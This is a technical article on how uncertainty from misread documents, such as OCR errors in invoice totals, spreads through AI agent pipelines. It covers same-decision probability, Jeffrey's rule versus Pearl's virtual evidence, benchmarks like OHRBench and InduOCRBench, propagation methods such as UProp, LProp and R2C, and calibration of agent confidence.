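*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) defines the same-decision probability as the chance that a decision maker would decide the same way after learning certain facts that are still unknown. If the unknown fact is the true total, the same-decision probability for the invoice is 0.94 with a limit of 4,000 and 1 with a limit of 10,000. It measures how stable a decision is, not whether the decision is correct. An agent that has misunderstood the rule can have a same-decision probability of 1 and be wrong every time, so the 97 percent still has to be factored in separately.

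In one of their examples, two sensors both report a positive result. Together, the results make a hypothesis 88 percent probable, and the decision maker acts if the probability is at least 60 percent. But each sensor might be truthful, stuck on positive, or reporting the opposite of what it detects. Of the nine combinations, five would bring the probability below 60 percent and reverse the decision. Those five have a combined probability of 2.5 percent, so the same-decision probability is 97.5 percent.

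The distance between the current estimate and the threshold is not enough to show whether further inputs could reverse a decision. Chen and colleagues give an example with four sensors, two of which have reported, and a threshold of 0.5. With one set of sensors, the current probability is 0.775, but there is a 22 percent chance that the remaining two would reverse the decision. With another set, the current probability is only 0.599, but no further report could reverse the decision.

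Similarly, if an invoice limit is 4,000 and only the last digit of a 3,900 reading is in doubt, the decision is safe even though the reading is close to the limit. A reading of 1,200 is much further from the limit, but the decision is at risk if the 1 could be a 7. A company that changes its limit also has to recalculate, since a reading that was safe before may no longer be. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, works out how the measure changes with the decision threshold.

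The average also accounts for passages that a search failed to find. Suppose the search misses the appendix about new suppliers one time in ten, and one in twenty of the invoices below the limit comes from a new supplier. The omission causes a wrong payment only when both happen, so the agent is right on 0.97 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.05), or 96.5 percent, of the invoices below the limit. This overall figure does not show that accuracy is lower for invoices from new suppliers, at 0.97 × 0.9, or 87 percent.

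### Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's virtual evidence

Ordinary Bayesian updating treats the evidence as certain. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that remains in doubt, such as something seen by candlelight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as a generalization of the ordinary method. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, write Jeffrey's rule as an average of the conclusion's probability under each possible observation, weighted by how probable each observation now is. This is the same calculation as for the invoice.

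Virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1988), uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if one possibility is true than if another is. This ratio doesn't include how common the possibilities were beforehand. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio.

Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015), in *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, illustrate this with character recognition. A blurred letter could be v, u or n, and an OCR program reports that this image would arise with probability 0.8 if the writer meant v, 0.4 if u and 0.1 if n. These figures measure only how well the shape matches each letter, so they have to be combined with how common each letter is. In English text, roughly 1.0 percent of letters are v, 2.8 percent are u and 6.7 percent are n. Multiplying the two sets of figures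 and rescaling gives u a probability of 43 percent, v 31 percent and n 26 percent, so u is the most probable letter even though v matches the shape best.

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method can give very different answers to what sounds like the same question. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 percent of people. The test for it is positive for 90 percent of those who have the disease and 5 percent of those who do not. Someone sees the result in poor light and is 80 percent sure it is positive. The probability of disease is about 15 percent after a positive result and 0.1 percent after a negative one, so Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 12 percent. Pearl's method gives 3 percent.

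The gap arises because only about 6 percent of all tests are positive. Jeffrey's rule takes the 80 percent as the final probability that this one was positive. Pearl's method treats it as evidence favoring a positive result by four to one, which raises the probability of a positive result from 6 percent to about 20 percent.

An invoice agent faces the same ambiguity when it reads a total as 3,200 with a score of 0.94. Suppose this supplier has billed 8,200 nine times as often as 3,200. If the score already accounts for that history, the probability of "no approval needed" under the limit of 4,000 remains 0.91. If the score reflects only the shape of the digit, the history lowers the odds for 3,200 from almost 16 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The probability that the total is 3,200 is then 0.64, and the probability that the conclusion is right is 0.62.

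Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it, but concedes that this is vague guidance. Munk and colleagues offer a more practical test based on what the uncertainty statement describes. Jeffrey's rule fits a statement about how likely each value is to be the true one, and virtual evidence fits a statement about how likely the observation would be under each value. They show in experiments that choosing the wrong interpretation can change the results greatly.

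Software can make the choice without the user noticing. Ben Mrad and colleagues checked nine programs for Bayesian networks (models of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) as they stood in 2014. Four used the name "soft evidence" for Pearl's method, although other researchers use that name for evidence given as a probability distribution. If a developer had entered 0.94 and 0.06 as final probabilities in those four programs, the software would have treated them as relative likelihoods and combined them with the network's existing probabilities.

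The two kinds of number can be converted into each other. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyzes both methods in a common framework. Dividing the final odds by the odds before the observation gives the ratio that Pearl's method needs, but in practice the earlier odds are hard to know.

### Using the same evidence twice

Both methods assume that once the true value is known, whatever produced the reading program's score has no further bearing on the conclusion. For Jeffrey's rule, philosophers call this condition rigidity. This assumption allows a developer to multiply the 0.94 from the reading program by the 0.97 from a test of the agent on ordinary invoices.

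The assumption fails if whatever makes a digit hard to read also matters to the policy. Suppose the smudge is a pen stroke across the digit, and the policy requires approval for any altered invoice. If half of such strokes are alterations, the chance that "no approval needed" is right falls to about 0.49 even if the total really is 3,200, and the overall figure falls from 0.91 to 0.46. The law of total probability still holds, but it was a mistake to use a reasoning figure from ordinary invoices for one with a pen stroke on it.

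Double counting happens when the agent adds information that the reading program's score already includes. Suppose the shape of the digit favours 3 over 8 by just under 4 to 1, and the supplier's past invoices were for 3,200 four times as often as for 8,200. A reading program that uses both facts reaches odds of almost 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the agent then looks up the same invoices and multiplies by four again, the odds rise to about 63 to 1 and the probability to 0.984. The apparent chance of a misreading falls from 6 percent to 1.6 percent without any new evidence.

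This is probably a greater risk with newer reading programs. The OCR program in the letter example ignores how common letters are, so the agent can safely add that information. VLMs and speech recognition programs already use what they have learned about likely text, and a developer usually can't tell how much of a score comes from the image or audio. Unless the developer knows that the score is based only on the image or audio, it is safer to add only information that the program did not have, and to treat the score as a final probability once tests have shown it to be calibrated.

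The same problem arises if a second program reads the figure and gives 3,200 a probability of 0.70. Under Jeffrey's rule, each new distribution replaces the last, so the final answer is 0.70 or 0.94, depending on which program ran second. Jacobs points out that the order makes no difference under Pearl's method. The odds multiply, and the probability rises to 0.97. That increase is justified only if the two programs err independently and each score reflects only the image. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces the difference between the two methods when combining several pieces of evidence to this assumption of independence. If the second program saw the first one's output, as in the Arabic manuscript experiment, multiplying the odds partly counts the first reading twice.

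Trpin (2019) argues in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that Jeffrey's rule is not always safe over a sequence of uncertain observations, even when rigidity holds and none of the observations is misleading. This is less of a risk for an agent reading a single invoice than for one that keeps revising a belief over many steps. Munk and colleagues show that the distribution over readings can also be inconsistent with the model that receives it. For example, an agent whose records rule out 8,200 for this supplier cannot consistently accept a 6 percent chance of it. In such cases, Munk and colleagues suggest changing the model or obtaining better data.

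### Twenty fields at once

If a program reads an invoice with twenty fields and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the probability that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, provided the errors are independent. If they are not, the probability can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99.

A batch of 1,000 invoices shows where these limits come from. It contains 20,000 fields, about 200 of them wrong. If no invoice has more than one error, 200 invoices contain a mistake and 80 percent are perfect. If the errors are concentrated in as few invoices as possible, ten invoices have every field wrong and 99 percent are perfect. If the errors are independent, about 182 invoices contain a mistake.

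In general, the chance that every field is right is at most the accuracy of the least accurate field and at least one minus the sum of the error rates (or zero, if that sum is more than one). This range becomes very wide as accuracy falls.

| Accuracy of each of twenty fields | Errors never fall together | Errors independent | Errors always fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
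| 99% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

As with the digits of an account number, errors probably fall together often enough to make the independent figure a cautious estimate. For two fields with accuracies p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the exact formula, in which ρ is the correlation between getting one right and getting the other right:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

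For two fields that are each 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance that both are correct is 0.980 if the correlation ρ is 0 and 0.985 if ρ is 0.5. Correlation matters much more for less reliable steps. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.25 if they are independent, 0.5 if they always succeed or fail together, and zero if one always fails when the other succeeds. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the chance that all of them succeed. The next section covers how strongly errors are correlated in real agent runs.

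Lin and colleagues also note that multiplication is exact whenever each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The invoice calculation meets this condition because the 97 percent is the agent's accuracy when the total is right. Multiplying 0.94 by an accuracy measured over all runs, including those with misread totals, would count some of the errors from misreading twice.

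Few decisions depend on all twenty fields. If approval depends only on the supplier, the total and the currency, the chance that all three are right is at least 0.97, however the errors are related. An agent that reported 0.82 as its confidence in those three fields would greatly overstate the doubt.

### What a list of readings adds to a score

To average its confidence over the possible readings, the agent needs the probability of each reading, not just the most likely one. Suppose it knows only that 3,200 has a probability of 0.94. "No approval needed" is then right with probability 0.91 if the other 0.06 belongs to 8,200, but 0.97 if it belongs to 3,280. A list of alternatives with their probabilities shows which case applies. It also lets the agent test each reading against the rest of the page, for example by checking whether the invoice's line items add up to 3,200 or 8,200.

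Speech recognition programs have long produced lists of candidate transcripts. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an established design in which the program combines scores for the sounds with a simple language model. It returns either an n-best list, which contains the n most probable transcripts, or a lattice, a network in which each path is one transcript and paths share the stretches on which they agree. A stronger language model can then rescore the candidates. Keeping only the top candidate still wastes information, because a lower-ranked one may be right where the top one is wrong. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to write a new transcript from the whole list, with mixed results.

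Naderi and colleagues tested correction without a list. They gave GPT-4 only the best transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, and only if at least one word had a confidence below 0.7. On clear recordings, the word error rate fell from 8.1 to 5.7 percent for the smallest Whisper model but rose from 2.8 to 3.2 percent for the largest. Newer models may do better, but some errors leave little evidence in the text of what the speaker said. In one example, "fedosya's face made her anxious" was transcribed as "the dose used to face nature anxious". An older language model changed only the last word, wrongly, to "anxiously".

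*Solving the problem of cascading errors* criticizes written-language processing pipelines in which each stage passes on only its best answer, because errors then compound. It treats the stages as linked variables in a Bayesian network and uses sampling to find the best overall answer. An invoice agent could similarly draw a total at random according to its probability, run the approval step on it, and repeat this many times.

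OCR programs have computed alternative readings and then discarded them. Kumar and Ré (2011), in *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*, describe an insurance company searching its scanned claims for "Ford". In their example, the most probable reading of one claim is "F0 rd", with a probability of 0.21, while "Ford" has a probability of 0.12. The search misses this claim if the database keeps only the most probable reading, but can return it with a probability of 0.12 if the database keeps the alternatives.

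They then tested how much to keep. The table shows their results for a search of scanned acts of Congress for citations of the form "U.S.C. 2" plus three digits. It gives recall and precision, the share of results that were real citations. Their method, Staccato, cuts each line into chunks and keeps several readings of each.

| What the database kept for each line | Recall | Precision | Seconds per search |
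|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25 best readings | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Staccato chunks | 0.76 | 0.73 | 3.36 |
| Full network of readings | 1.00 | 0.25 | 150 |

In a search for the word "President", keeping 25 readings of each line instead of one found no additional matches, because the top readings differed in only a few places. Splitting each line into chunks and keeping several readings of each chunk avoids much of this repetition. Four chunks with three readings each take up the space of twelve short strings but represent 81 versions of the line.

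### What the calculations cost

A single score takes almost no storage, but it leaves the agent with a range of answers. Kumar and Ré found in 2011 that storing a full network increased the size of a 200-page book from 400 kilobytes of text to more than 2 gigabytes, and that searches could take over a thousand times as long. Computers are faster now, but the ratios still give an idea of the extra storage and search time. An agent that needs only a few named values can avoid most of this by keeping two or three readings of each field.

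The agent also has to work out what it would do under each reading. If the approval rule is a line of code, checking 8,200 as well as 3,200 takes no noticeable time. If a language model makes the decision, each alternative requires another run.

Random sampling is simple to set up but inefficient for a single field. An agent would need about 560 runs to estimate the 0.94 with a standard error of one percentage point, while trying both readings takes two. Small samples can also miss the alternative reading. Even if a VLM produced 8,200 in exactly 6 percent of its readings, more than half of all ten-reading samples would not include it.

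A drawback of Pearl's method is that someone has to estimate how often each true value produces a given image or score, and how common each value was to begin with. This usually means checking many fields against their pages. Jeffrey's rule needs only final probabilities, but those have to be calibrated, which also takes checked examples.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of doubtful fields. Twenty fields with three possible readings each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Chen and colleagues report that computing the same-decision probability exactly is extremely hard in general, although their algorithm handled some artificial networks with up to 100 variables. An invoice agent can usually avoid the problem by dropping every field that could not affect the action. If approval depends on only three of those fields, 27 combinations remain.

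## What happens to input errors and warnings inside working pipelines?

A language model can often answer correctly from text with scattered misread characters. It does much worse when the extraction program has broken up a table, mixed columns together or dropped formatting that carried meaning. Warnings such as confidence scores may also never reach the step that needs them, or may mean something different by the time they do. Methods that pass uncertainty estimates from step to step make wrong answers easier to detect, but researchers have mostly tested them on searching and reasoning, not on misread documents.

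### From misread pages to wrong answers

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages retrieved from a collection. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, the first benchmark to measure how errors in optical character recognition (OCR) affect such systems. It contains 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions about them. The researchers compared OCR output with text that experts had corrected by hand, and scored retrieval, answering and the two together. Even with the best OCR system, scores were at least 14 percent lower than with the corrected text.

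OHRBench also added two kinds of error in controlled amounts. "Semantic noise" consisted of realistic misreadings, produced by running OCR on deliberately damaged page images. "Formatting noise" consisted of variations in markup, such as extra spaces, bold and italic commands, or a table written in a different notation. Misreadings consistently made results worse, while the effect of formatting depended on the search program and the language model. OHRBench treated formatting noise as irrelevant to meaning, but formatting does affect the meaning of some business documents.

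Sun and colleagues introduce InduOCRBench, their benchmark of difficult workplace documents, with the example of a contract that sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day. The contract still shows the earlier terms, "ninety (90)" and "$5,000", with a line through them. The OCR program copies every character correctly but drops the strikethrough, so the language model receives "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". When asked about the terms, the model fails to identify which apply and attributes the confusion to drafting errors in the contract.

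This extraction would get a perfect score on a character check, even though its meaning differs from the page's. The model's output flagged a problem but attributed it to the document instead of the extraction, so a person who trusted the answer might ask a lawyer to redraft a clear clause. The leftover words were visibly odd in this case, but if the parties had struck out a whole sentence, the extracted text would have read smoothly and included a term that no longer applied.

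To build the benchmark, Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from 12 industries. Most had simple layouts, but 11 difficult types caused a disproportionate share of failures. These types are extremely long pages, extremely wide pages, tables that continue across pages, multiple columns, watermarks, busy backgrounds, very high resolution, handwriting, historical books, varied fonts, and text whose styling carries meaning. The final benchmark has 570 documents with 3,402 pages. All ten reading systems tested scored lower on it than on OmniDocBench, the common test of page reading. The table shows seven of the ten.

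| System | Overall, OmniDocBench | Overall, InduOCRBench | Tables, OmniDocBench | Tables, InduOCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-OCR | 94.1 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 52.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.9 | 78.2 | 90.9 | 72.0 |
| MinerU2.5 | 90.7 | 72.5 | 88.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.2 | 70.9 | 86.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 63.3 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 81.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 52.0 | 67.1 | 37.2 |

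Scores fell less on plain text than on tables. Hunyuan-OCR's text score fell by about 10 points and its table score by 39. Most of these systems date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, but the same kinds of damage are likely to persist.

Sun and colleagues then put each system's text through the same RAG pipeline. A program cut the text into short passages, a search selected the ten most relevant to each question, and GPT-5 answered from them. A different model graded the answers. The results for nine document types, averaged over the ten reading systems, were as follows.

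| Document type | OCR score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Styling that carries meaning | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Very high resolution | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Busy backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Extremely wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Extremely long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

Given perfect text, GPT-5 answered every question correctly in the main comparison but averaged only 89.8 percent in a later analysis. The paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the loss caused by OCR is uncertain, though the ranking of document types by that loss probably isn't much affected.

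Pages with styled text and pages with watermarks have nearly the same OCR score, but GPT-5 answered far fewer questions correctly about the styled pages. The questions explain part of this gap. GPT-5 generated the questions for most document types, but people wrote those for the styled pages and made them refer to underlined, bold or red text. No model could answer such a question from text without the styling. The loss would be smaller for a company whose staff never ask about text styling.

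### When the model repairs bad text

Sun and colleagues argue that the language model makes up for misread characters on pages with watermarks, busy backgrounds or very high resolution. These pages keep their overall structure, so the surrounding words often show what a misread word should be. But OCR programs often get the reading order wrong on historical books, which leaves the model without coherent context.

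This is plausible, but higher answer accuracy than OCR accuracy doesn't prove it, because answer accuracy is a share of questions and OCR accuracy measures similarity between texts. If a program misreads a fifth of a page, most questions may still concern the other four-fifths, and the model can answer those without repairing anything. A direct test would use only questions whose answers lie in misread text. Repair also relies on the same expectations about language that lead VLMs to silently rewrite unusual words, so it should work better for a damaged common word than for a damaged account number.

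To find where the failures arise, the researchers measured the drop in search recall and in correct answers when they used text from PaddleOCR-VL instead of perfect text.

| Where it fails | Document type | Drop in recall (points) | Drop in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Extremely long or wide pages | about 22 | 20 to 22 |
| Answering | Styling that carries meaning | 10.6 | 41.2 |
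| Both | Multiple columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Both | Tables across pages | 11.1 | 22.0 |

On extremely long and wide pages, the search fails to find the evidence, and answer quality drops about as much as retrieval quality. Checking whether the retrieved passages cover the question might catch this. For styled text, the search usually finds the right passage, and roughly 30 points of the loss arise after retrieval. A coverage check would pass these cases because the passage is relevant and contains the right words.

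Changing the search program or the way the text was cut into passages made little difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text, its average accuracy fell from 73.5 to 52.9 percent, although it rose from 40.3 to 51.6 percent on styled text. They conclude that images do not remove the effect of OCR errors, which their figures only partly support. When GPT-5 answered from text, OCR errors in the text used for both the search and the answer lowered its accuracy by 16 points on average. When it answered from images, OCR errors in the search text lowered its accuracy by only one point. The images mostly protected GPT-5 from OCR errors, but its accuracy with them was much lower to begin with. A system that looked at the image only when the text seemed odd might combine some of the accuracy of text with some of the protection of images, though the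 study did not test one.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose the reading program assigns a probability of 0.94 to an invoice total of 3,200, as in the earlier example with an approval limit of 4,000. It passes "Total: 3,200" to the language model without the probability. The model concludes that the invoice needs no approval and reports 97 percent confidence, which is correct if the total is right. It then calls a payment tool, which accepts a supplier and an amount but not a probability. The log records "confidence: 97 percent". A clerk who reads the log will probably take this as the chance that skipping approval was right, but that chance is 91 percent.

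Nothing in this pipeline malfunctioned, but it lost the 0.94 score at the first handoff and applied the 97 percent, which described one inference, to the whole decision. Better record-keeping at the end would not recover the lost score. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that later human oversight cannot restore a signal lost in a handoff between software components.

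Their survey proposes recording five things about any signal of doubt: what the signal is, what it is about, what someone will use it for, where it is available, and whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. It follows a case in which an employee asks a company's policy assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. The search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. The system records that coverage is poor, and can then search again or let the model draft an answer. If the model drafts one, its confidence in the draft passes through the stages below.

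| Where the signal is | Form | What it is about | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Internal confidence | Whether the draft is sound | Guiding the model's own output |
| In the system's data | Score attached to the draft | Whether the draft is sound | Deciding whether to answer, stop or escalate |
| On the employee's screen | Warning that contractor rules seem incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Helping a person judge |
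| In a governance record | Note that contractor questions often need escalation | Whether the assistant is suitable for such questions | Reviewing how the company uses it |

Between the second and third rows, doubt about an answer becomes a statement that policy text is missing. The statement happens to be right here, because the search had separately recorded poor coverage. But a low score for the draft could also mean that the model had found all the rules and struggled to apply them. With the same warning, the employee would then look for a document that doesn't exist. To word the warning correctly, the system has to keep the coverage signal separate from the model's confidence until it writes the warning.

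An agent that tracks its confidence at every step may still have no measure of confidence for its input. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a tool's reply carries no token probabilities from the agent's model. Mao also warns that a confident mistake can produce a misleading reply, which then makes the next step look more certain than it should. Mao proposes sorting replies into broad categories, such as success, partial result, error and empty, and lowering the agent's confidence when a reply contradicts what the agent expected. An OCR call that returned the wrong total would count as a success, so this remedy would not lower the agent's confidence in the misread total.

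### Measuring doubt inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure how much of an agent's doubt at one step comes from earlier steps. If x is the task and yₜ is the decision at step t, the total splits into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x)

The first term, intrinsic uncertainty, is the entropy that remains in the current decision once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, which the paper calls extrinsic uncertainty, is the uncertainty the agent inherits from those earlier decisions, measured as the mutual information between them and the current one.

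Suppose an agent first opens an approval policy, with equal chances of opening last year's or this year's, and then always follows the one it opened. Last year's policy requires it to pay, and this year's requires it to ask the manager. The second step has zero intrinsic uncertainty and one bit of inherited uncertainty. A method that sampled only that step would find the same decision every time and report no uncertainty.

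Measuring inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible branch. UProp instead runs the task ten times. At each step of each run, it draws ten candidate decisions and follows one of them. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the candidates at earlier steps differed from the decisions the agent followed. A five-step task takes about 500 generated decisions.

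Duan and colleagues tested the method with five models on tasks in a Linux operating system and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The average AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones was 0.771 on the Linux tasks, against 0.748 for the best of seven older methods. On StrategyQA it was 0.628 against 0.593, which is better but still weak. Leaving out the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points.

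The inherited part also made up most of the total at later steps, partly because the measure adds a contribution for every earlier decision.

Inherited uncertainty in this sense is different from input uncertainty. UProp assumes that the agent's decisions determine the environment's reply, so an OCR tool that misreads a document the same way in every run won't necessarily raise either of its uncertainty terms.

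### Passing on the alternatives

A number that measures inherited doubt still doesn't tell the next step what else might be true, as a list of alternative readings would.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a list of candidate answers. Each candidate comes with a weight and a compressed copy of the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the model computes while processing text. The receiving step sees this list, the question and any new evidence, but not the text that the first step had read. A small trained network then adjusts the weights. In a simple version of the update,

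new weight of candidate i ∝ old weight of candidate i × exp(ρᵢ)

where ρᵢ expresses how far the new evidence favors that candidate. Suppose 3,200 has a weight of 0.94 and 8,200 has 0.06, and the network gives them factors of 1 and 40 after reading line items that add up to 8,200. The products are 0.94 and 2.4, so 8,200 now has a weight of 0.72. The multiplication resembles Pearl's virtual evidence, except that LProp learns the factors from labelled examples. Some versions also mix the old weights with probabilities based on the new evidence alone.

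Shi and colleagues compared LProp with UProp and three other methods on four kinds of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong final answers.

| Questions | LProp, Qwen3-8B | Best rival, Qwen3-8B | LProp, Mistral-7B | Best rival, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
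| BoolQ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| StrategyQA | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp also gave the most accurate answers in all eight settings and used on average 71 percent fewer tokens than UProp. UProp's AUROC in this comparison ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. The comparison probably favors LProp because it was trained on labelled examples for each setting, while UProp works by sampling and needs no such training.

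The most useful experiment for pipeline design changed only what one step passed to the next. With Qwen3-8B, passing the full list, including hidden states, corrected more initially wrong answers than passing only the probabilities or a text summary of up to 128 tokens. It also gave the highest final accuracy on all four question sets. The hidden states therefore carried information that the probabilities alone did not.

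Most companies that use a commercial model can't apply the method, because it needs access to hidden states and providers usually expose only text or token probabilities. The trained parts also work only with the model they were fitted to. The list of candidates stays fixed after the first step. On HotpotQA it includes an "other" category for answers the first step missed, but the method can't identify those answers. If an invoice reader never proposed 8,200, LProp couldn't promote it. Shi and colleagues did not test LProp on misread documents.

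### Disturbing the search

The methods described so far start from the agent's own variation or its own candidates. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, deliberately disturb an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning. Their method, R2C, first records the agent's most likely answer. It then reruns the task several times, each time making one of three changes:

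- It rewords a search query at a randomly chosen step but keeps the reasoning that led to it.
- It tells the model at a randomly chosen step to treat the information found so far as unhelpful or misleading, and to search again.
- It has the model check at the end whether the answer meets the requirements of the question.

The agent continues from the changed step, so a reworded query can retrieve different documents and lead to different reasoning. The confidence score is the share of reruns that end in the original answer. This is self-consistency, except that the reruns vary the evidence as well as the wording of the output.

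Across three sets of questions and five systems, R2C had an average AUROC of about 0.82, more than 5 percent better than the best existing methods. It needed about three reruns, while the others used ten, and it cut the number of generated tokens by a factor of about 2.5. Its reruns retrieved 25 different documents on average, compared with 16 for other methods. This fits the explanation that varied evidence makes the score more informative. However, three reruns can produce only four different scores, so a company could not set a fine threshold.

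R2C should be good at exposing a missing passage. If an invoice agent has not found the appendix on new suppliers, a reworded search may find it, change the decision and lower the score. R2C would not expose a total that the OCR program misread before the document entered the collection, because every search would return the same wrong figure.

The score also combines uncertainty about the search and the reasoning. A developer could record which changes altered the answer. If only rewording the query altered it, the search would be the first thing to check. Soudani and colleagues report only the combined score and did not test this approach.

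### Calibrated steps and unreliable runs

Multiplying well-calibrated confidences for each step does not necessarily give a calibrated confidence for the whole run, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss. Suppose one toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25. But the steps are linked, as in the previous section's example, so the run succeeds half the time if both need heads and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

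The size of this effect in practice depends on how strongly errors are linked. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores in up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan computed by an expert program. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would get through them without an error, but 62 percent did. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14 and 27 percent. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

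Overconfident steps have the opposite effect, making the estimate for the whole chain too high, and this effect can be much larger. In a second experiment, models answered chains of four independent questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for individual answers, but between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product across the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.47, while the link between errors shifted it by only 0.05. For a short document pipeline, checking the calibration of each step is therefore probably more urgent than modelling how the steps' errors are related. If three independent steps each report 0.97 confidence but succeed 90 percent of the time, multiplying the reported values gives a 91 percent success rate for the run, when the true rate is 73 percent.

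An agent can also directly forecast whether the whole run will succeed. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues asked for this forecast at every step and compared it with a simple model whose only input was the number of steps so far.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 1 to 10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 41 to 50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
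| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step count alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Both agents were far too confident late in a run, which could happen even if their confidence never rose. Successful runs finish early, so those still going at step 41 are mostly failures, and an agent that kept repeating its first forecast would become increasingly overconfident. The step count also predicts outcomes well because longer runs are more likely to fail.

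The result was different on HotpotQA, where runs last about three steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, though they were much too high throughout. Qwen2.5-32B's forecast was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Applying a single correction to all the forecasts cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence. A company that monitors long runs would need to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

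In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents reported about 85 percent confidence in their action at that step. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as good as the one before the error, but no more than one in ten went on to succeed, largely because the agent had used too many steps. An ALFWorld agent can see that the object it wants is not where it looked, but an invoice agent that starts from a misread total may get no such signal before it pays.

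## Can the reliability of an extracted value be measured?

If an invoice total of 8,400 is extracted as 3,400, the extracted text doesn't reveal the error, so any warning has to come from measurements taken during extraction. These measurements can work well on documents like those used to develop them. In the two largest tests below, scores that combined these measurements ranked right values above wrong ones at least nine times in ten, while a model's stated confidence was sometimes little better than chance. The combined scores are less dependable as probabilities, and some stop working on an unfamiliar kind of form.

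The table lists the available signals, each with an invoice error that can escape it.

| Signal | What it measures | An error that can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model's own estimate | A subtotal returned as the total with 98 percent confidence |
| Token probability | How strongly the model preferred the text it wrote | A clearly printed figure copied from the wrong line |
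| Self-consistency | Whether repeated samples agree | A smudged 8 that the model reads as a 3 every time |
| OCR confidence | How well the OCR program recognized the characters | A perfectly read due date returned as the issue date |
| Image sharpness | How crisp the print around the value is | A wrong digit that a copier reproduced cleanly |
| Position on the page | Whether the value is where that field usually appears | A misread digit in the usual place |
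| Checksum or sum | Whether the digits obey a known rule | The valid account number of another company |
| Second model | Whether another reader returns the same value | An error that both models make |
| Internal states | Whether the model's activity resembles its activity during past errors | An error on a form unlike any in the training examples |

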